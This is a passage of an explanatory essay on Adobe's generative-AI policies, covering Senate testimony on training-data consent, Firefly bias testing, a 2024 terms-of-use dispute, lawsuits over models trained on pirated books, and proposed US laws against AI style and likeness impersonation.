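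Stability AI already accepted opt-outs, and Brooks testified that it had received requests covering 160 million images. Senator Alex Padilla of California asked him how a model could unlearn an image it had trained on. Brooks said the company removed such images from the data for future models. But some new releases were only adjusted versions of an old model and might keep what the old one had learned.

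Ortiz thought this made opting out close to useless. She said that a trained model can't unlearn a work, and that many artists don't know their work is in a dataset or how to write the file meant to keep crawlers away. She proposed that developers start again with public-domain works and license anything more. Harleston also wanted consent for every work, and said artists can't opt out if they don't know what developers have taken. He didn't think payment always settled the matter, since some artists refuse certain uses, as the Beatles did for years with streaming.

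When Klobuchar asked whether a company could train a sophisticated model without using copyrighted material unless it had consent, Rao said, "We have done it." Firefly is evidence, at least for images, against developers' usual objection to opt-in consent, which is that nobody can negotiate over billions of pictures. Harleston also answered that objection, saying that licensed music services take in millions of songs a week.

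Adobe could train Firefly on licensed data because it already owned a large stock library, while a start-up without one would have to buy access. Rao also worried about fields where little licensed data exists, which is partly why he wanted governments to support access to data. An opt-out keeps most of the web available to developers because it includes the work of anyone who does nothing, which Ortiz's rule would exclude. Most artists probably never hear about the choice, so the default determines whether their work is used.

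### Bias testing and the "lawyer" prompt

Rao's other argument for broad access to data was that small datasets produce biased models. Adobe had set up an AI ethics team about four years before the hearing and adopted principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Its engineers assess new AI features for possible harm, and a review board drawn from across the company examines those with the greatest potential impact.

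For Firefly, the team wrote hundreds of prompts and checked who appeared in the pictures. When the team first tried "lawyer", Firefly produced only white men. Rao told Padilla that, as a general counsel, he thought some of the lawyers should look like him, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

Rao named two remedies. Adobe could add more diverse pictures to the training data, if it sourced them ethically, or it could add filters to the model that force a chosen mix of people for certain prompts. Filters weaken his case for more data, because they can correct the mix of lawyers in the images without new pictures. But someone at Adobe has to decide what the right mix is, and the team can only correct prompts it has thought to test.

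### The terms-of-use dispute of June 2024

In early June 2024, Adobe required Photoshop users to accept updated terms before they could continue working. The terms said Adobe might access users' content "through both automated and manual methods", for example to review it. An older clause gave Adobe a licence to use, reproduce and modify content in order to operate or improve its services.

Users feared that Adobe would train Firefly on their work or look at their confidential client projects. Adobe had said it did neither, apart from limited access for purposes such as screening for illegal material. But the users' reading of the licence was reasonable, because Adobe had relied on similarly broad wording in the Stock contract when it trained Firefly, and Stock contributors had found out afterwards.

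Rao and Scott Belsky, then Adobe's chief strategy officer, replied in a joint blog post on 10 June. They wrote that Adobe had never trained generative AI on customers' content or taken ownership of their work, and promised clearer terms. Adobe published the new terms on 18 June. According to its page about generative AI, they explicitly commit Adobe not to train on users' content and state that users own what they make. The commitment excludes pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock, which remain under the contributors' separate contract.

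The new wording was an improvement for Photoshop users because a company can abandon a policy in a blog post more easily than a promise in a contract. The protection still depends on Adobe not changing the contract again.

### Pirated books and partner models

The promises about Firefly did not cover all of Adobe's AI. In December 2025 Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides to getting published, filed a proposed class action against Adobe over SlimLM, a family of small language models that help with documents on phones. She alleges that Adobe trained the models on pirated books, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025). Adobe's researchers had described SlimLM in November 2024, two months after Rao left, and it is unclear what part, if any, he had in its development.

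Adobe says it trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, an open-source dataset released by the chip company Cerebras. Lyon's case depends on her claim that SlimPajama derives from RedPajama, which included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Adobe denies the allegations, according to TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work*. Rao had warned Tillis about merged datasets of this kind, but he cited the difficulty they pose as a reason to require less disclosure. That difficulty is also a reason for developers to check the data they use, particularly since *Bartz*.

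A second proposed class action followed on 18 May 2026, adding claims about Nemotron, a family of language models that Adobe allegedly helped Nvidia develop using books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. The plaintiff's lawyers, Saveri Law Firm, cite Firefly's yearly payments as evidence that Adobe admits it must get permission and pay. The payments don't establish that, because Adobe can pay for data to avoid a lawsuit without conceding that it would lose one, which is how Rao explained the decision in 2023. Paying for Firefly's data while allegedly using pirated books does more to undermine Adobe's claim to respect creators, since that respect is hard to limit to people who make pictures.

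Since April 2025, Adobe has also offered other companies' generators in the Firefly app, beginning with models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Adobe did not choose the training data for these models. It says its agreements forbid the partners to train on its customers' content, which protects those customers but not the artists whose work the partners had already trained on. On the same page, Adobe says of companies that train on web content without permission, "We do not believe this is fair toward creators". Rao had avoided saying this to the Senate, where he defended access to data and called licensing the path Adobe chose.

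## The proposed federal right against AI impersonation

Adobe licensed Firefly's training data, but people could still imitate an artist with another company's generator. Rao told the Senate that Adobe's customers wanted to know what happens when someone uses AI to copy their style and then competes with them. Copyright often can't help them because it doesn't protect style.

Rao proposed the FAIR right to fill this gap. Members of Congress have since introduced three bills that overlap with it, but none has become law. Adobe backs the bill closest to Rao's proposal.

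### What an artist would have to prove

Rao described the right briefly in his testimony, in an exchange with Coons and in written answers to Tillis. Taken together, his descriptions would require an artist to show that:

- someone used an AI tool;
- that person intended to impersonate her;
- the purpose was commercial;
- the result imitated her style or, in some of his descriptions, her likeness.

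The illustrator could then sue that person herself and collect statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law. Rao wanted them because an artist's actual loss is hard to prove. If someone pays $15 for an imitation, the illustrator can rarely show that the buyer would otherwise have paid her.

The defendant would normally be the user of the AI tool. When Tillis asked who should be liable if a generator infringes copyright, Rao wrote that a person who deliberately uses AI to impersonate an artist should be held responsible. He thought the toolmaker's liability should usually depend on its contract with the user, as with Adobe's indemnity for Firefly customers. That contract can determine whether the user or the toolmaker pays for a lawsuit, but the artist isn't a party to it, so it doesn't give her a claim against the toolmaker.

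### One illustrator and four imitators

Suppose an illustrator of children's books is known for scratchy ink foxes in pale watercolour. A seller types her name into an AI image generator, asks for foxes and sells the results as prints. Rao designed the right for this kind of case, because the seller used AI for profit and his prompt is good evidence that he intended to imitate her.

A fan who types the same prompt and hangs the picture in his daughter's bedroom would not be liable under the proposed right, because he has no commercial purpose. This holds even though he also meant to copy the artist's style and might otherwise have bought one of her prints. Rao did not explain what would happen if the fan posted his picture of foxes online for anyone to download for free.

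Another user asks for "a cosy woodland scene in ink and watercolour" and gets something very like her work, perhaps because the developer trained the model on her books. He has never heard of her, and he sells the picture. She loses as much as she did to the first seller, but this user did not intend to impersonate her. Because Rao left the toolmaker's liability mostly to contract, the artist may have nobody to sue. The intent requirement also lets a dishonest user who knows her work describe its style without naming her and then call the resemblance an accident. She would probably need his prompt history to show otherwise.

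Finally, a painter studies her books and sells hand-painted foxes in her style. He imitates her intentionally and for money, but the FAIR right would not apply because he doesn't use AI. Adobe has since defended this distinction in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need*, arguing that AI automates imitation at a scale and speed unlike traditional artistic influence. That is a good reason to worry about generators in general, but a weaker reason to punish someone who sells ten AI prints and not a workshop that paints a thousand imitations by hand.

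### What Rao left open

Rao was inconsistent about whether the right covered likeness. In his written testimony, he proposed the anti-impersonation law for style and suggested a separate federal right of publicity for likenesses. At the hearing, he described the FAIR right as covering both. He told Coons that treating the problem as impersonation meant the right "would apply to everybody", including Sag, who had just said that Congress should protect ordinary people as well as celebrities from deepfakes.

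In the same answer, Rao said the law should focus on people who impersonate someone for commercial benefit. That would exclude many deepfakes that ordinary people have reason to fear, such as a fake video that a former partner makes out of spite. It would also exclude most political hoaxes. Klobuchar described one that may not have earned its maker anything, a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that people from one party shouldn't be able to vote.

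Rao also didn't explain what counts as impersonation. If the seller labels his foxes "made with AI, not by the artist", he deceives nobody and isn't impersonating her in the ordinary sense, but he still takes her customers, which is the harm Rao wanted to prevent. Rao told Coons that senators could work out the test in "6 months of deliberation".

### The argument over remedies

Coons thought the main issue with any new federal right was the remedy. Sag preferred injunctions, which are court orders to stop, and said these might require developers to retrain their models. He also accepted damages for losses a plaintiff could prove. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he opposed statutory damages because they attract "opportunistic lawyers, as well as genuinely aggrieved plaintiffs".

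Both Sag and Rao had a point. Klobuchar observed that artists like Ortiz don't have a general counsel and can't start a major lawsuit on their own. Without a fixed sum, few illustrators would sue over a handful of cheap prints. But a large fixed sum also gives leverage to people with weak claims. A hobbyist who receives a demand for tens of thousands of dollars may pay to settle, even if the style is common in picture books.

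Harleston wanted people to be able to sue but objected to the commercial test. Some of Universal's artists had found deepfakes of their voices singing lyrics they would never have agreed to sing. He said this could irreparably harm a career, whether or not anyone made money from it. His objection is convincing for voices and faces, but much less so for style. A fox in the illustrator's style does not make her appear to say anything, and her main complaint is the loss of work.

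Brooks, of Stability AI, accepted that legislation might make sense for improper uses of a person's likeness, especially their voice, such as a recording that falsely implies an endorsement. He wanted the law to treat "free experimentation with style" separately, though he admitted that the line was hard to draw and thought courts might have to draw it. The distinction suited Stability AI, whose generator was a popular way to experiment with style. The Senate Judiciary Committee has since approved a bill that covers likeness but not style.

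### Objections to owning a style

Unlike a face, the elements of a style usually don't belong to one person. James Grimmelmann, who teaches technology law at Cornell, has said there is "a lot of ambiguity" about what people mean by style, since some of its elements are common to a whole genre. Many illustrators use ink and watercolour, and many draw foxes. If the illustrator owns a combination of such features, other artists who use AI have to guess how much of it they may borrow.

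In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office called for federal legislation on digital replicas of a person's likeness, as the law firm Reed Smith reported. It did not recommend that the legislation cover artistic style, and it pointed to existing laws that could deal with some deceptive copying. A seller who signs his foxes with the illustrator's name, for instance, may already be breaking trademark law. The FAIR right would add most where nobody deceives the buyer, but the argument for a new right is more controversial in those cases.

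The proposed right also raises a free-speech objection. People borrow styles to mock, pay homage and comment, and Rao's commercial test does not remove the problem because the First Amendment also protects books and pictures that are for sale. Even laws limited to likeness raise this objection. In its *Board Resolution Legislation On Deep Fakes Digital Replicas* (2025), the International Trademark Association warned against bills that "weaken or insufficiently protect the fair use" of someone's persona in speech.

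Critics can also object that the FAIR right served Adobe. Rao introduced it to the senators with the words "even though Adobe has trained its AI on permitted work", and described an artist losing out to a model trained on her pictures. By his account, the problem lay mainly with generators trained on the web, not with Firefly. The law would have made it riskier to use Adobe's competitors for commercial work. It would also have helped the service Adobe was testing, in which customers pay to use an artist's style, since few people will pay for a style they can legally copy for free.

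Rao's account was too favorable to Firefly, since Rob Dobi, the Adobe Stock photographer, had already seen Firefly pictures that he thought could pass for his own. Still, the proposal isn't wrong just because Adobe stood to gain from it, and the seller in the first case does harm the illustrator. A more serious problem is that the right would leave out many of artists' losses. Ortiz testified that major productions were replacing artists with AI. A studio that does this with pictures in no particular artist's style impersonates nobody, so the artists it stops hiring would have no claim.

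### Three bills

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced the *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in the House on 20 December 2024. Coons introduced the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the Senate on 20 May 2026. Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced the *CREATOR Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House on 2 June 2026.

| | FAIR right | Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act | NO FAKES Act | CREATOR Act |
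|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Style, perhaps likeness | Likeness, voice and distinctive features of creative works | Voice and visual likeness | A visual artist's style, in still images |
| State of mind | Intent to impersonate | A purpose of duplication that is apparent from the replica | Knowledge that the replica is unauthorised | Intent to imitate, and knowledge that the work is a stylistic impersonation |
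| Commercial use | Required | Use with goods or services | Not required | Sale or any public distribution |
| Main defendants | Users | Whoever uses the replica with goods or services | People who publish replicas, makers of dedicated cloning tools, platforms that ignore notices | People who sell or publish imitations, makers of tools built and marketed for imitation, platforms that ignore notices |
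| Statutory damages | Yes, amount unspecified | None added | $5,000 per work for an individual, more for companies | $10,000 to $150,000 per work |
| Status in December 2026 | Never introduced as a bill | Expired in January 2025 | Awaiting a vote in the full Senate | In a House committee |

Issa's bill would have used trademark law, which deals with confusion about who made or approved a product. It covered computer-generated copies of any characteristic of a living person's creative works that the market associates only with that person. If a company put such a copy on its goods, a court would presume that buyers were likely to be confused unless the company proved otherwise.

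This could have covered the foxes, but only if they were "substantially indistinguishable" from the illustrator's own style and the intent to duplicate it was apparent from the pictures themselves. The bill also exempted creative works that were more artistic than commercial. A cereal company that put the foxes on its boxes would have risked liability, while the seller of prints could have argued that his were art. FastDemocracy's *HR 10550* (2024) lists no action after the bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee on the day Issa introduced it. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

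### Voices and faces in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has the most support of the three. Every senator who attended the 2023 hearing except Padilla is a sponsor. The bill would give every individual a right over "highly realistic" computer-generated replicas of their voice or visual likeness, so it would not protect the illustrator's drawings of foxes.

The bill follows Harleston on the commercial test. Anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica can be liable, whether or not they profit, so the bill would cover the spiteful former partner. It exempts uses such as news, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. It follows Rao on damages. A victim would get either the fixed sum or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. If she wins, the court must also make the defendant pay her reasonable lawyers' fees.

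Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence, so a Content Credential that truthfully identifies a cloned voice as synthetic would not protect the person who posted it. Klobuchar raised this problem with Brooks at the hearing, saying that a label at the end does not help an artist or candidate if everyone has already taken the replica to be real.

The right can last for up to 70 years after a person's death. Frank Sinatra died in 1998, but his heirs could register a claim because his recordings are still on sale. A record company with exclusive rights to those recordings could also sue. Anyone who repeated Coons's Sinatra song without permission could be liable unless a court considered it parody.

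Toolmakers would be liable if they designed a product primarily to clone specific people without permission, if it had little other commercial use, or if they marketed it for that purpose. Makers of general-purpose generators would normally not be liable. Platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice, and those that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove exact copies. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

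The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). But three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns, and Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). The White House had recommended in March that Congress protect people's voices and likenesses (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Senators were still debating the bill's effect on free speech in late November (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

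### Style in the CREATOR Act

The CREATOR Act is much closer to what Rao proposed, although Adobe began promoting it 21 months after he left. Louise Pentland, Adobe's chief legal officer, said it would draw a legal distinction between inspiration and impersonation, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*.

The bill gives visual artists control over "stylistic impersonation". This means an AI-generated picture that is designed to imitate an artist and reproduces a combination of her distinctive visual characteristics. The picture must also be likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for her work. The second alternative settles the question Rao left open about honest labels, because the seller could be liable even if he tells every buyer that she didn't make the foxes.

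Under the bill, an artist's characteristics must appear consistently in her published work and the public must associate them with her, so a beginner whose style nobody recognises yet would get no protection. Van Duyne told Axios that artists shouldn't have to register their styles, because an ordinary observer could recognise an imitation. Clarke, a Democratic co-sponsor, thought an independent arbitrator should assess artists' claims, but the bill doesn't create one.

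The first seller would probably be liable. Statutory damages start at $10,000 per work, so ten fox designs could cost him at least $100,000, however few prints he sold. Damages that large lend weight to Sag's warning. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the bill does not make a losing defendant pay the artist's lawyers, so she might still struggle to afford the case. The accidental imitator, the human painter and the fan who keeps his picture at home would not be liable.

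The fan who posts his fox pictures online faces more legal risk. The bill covers public distribution as well as sales, and its definition includes posting a picture free on a website. It has no exception for fan work, although Adobe says it targets "deliberate commercial impersonation" and does not restrict such work. The illustrator could seek an injunction and her actual losses if the fan knew his free pictures were likely to affect her market, but statutory damages apply only to commercial exploitation.

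The bill's text better supports Adobe's other assurances. It excludes general artistic influence, genre conventions and commonly used styles. It also exempts parody, but only if the parody comments on the artist or her style. Someone who uses her foxes to mock a politician would have to rely on the broader exemption for commentary. Neither exemption covers commercial work intended to mislead people about its source. Another clause preserves all speech that the First Amendment protects, but the courts would still have to decide how much of the law is enforceable.

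The bill would protect toolmakers more than the NO FAKES Act would. The maker of a general-purpose generator would be liable only if it both configured the system to imitate a particular artist and expressly marketed it for that purpose. A company that configured its system this way but didn't advertise it would not be liable. The bill would also bar lawsuits based solely on how a developer trained its model. Adobe now sells access to other companies' generators, so these rules would protect both Adobe and those companies. Adobe's customers could still be sued for what they make.

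It is unclear whether the bill would cover Adobe's own example. An AI company approached Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, with AI-generated imitations of her work to show off its technology. If the company showed them only to her, it did not distribute them publicly, so she would have to argue that using them in a sales pitch was commercial exploitation.

LegiScan's *CREATOR Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill has not advanced since. Both it and the NO FAKES Act will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. If they expire, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
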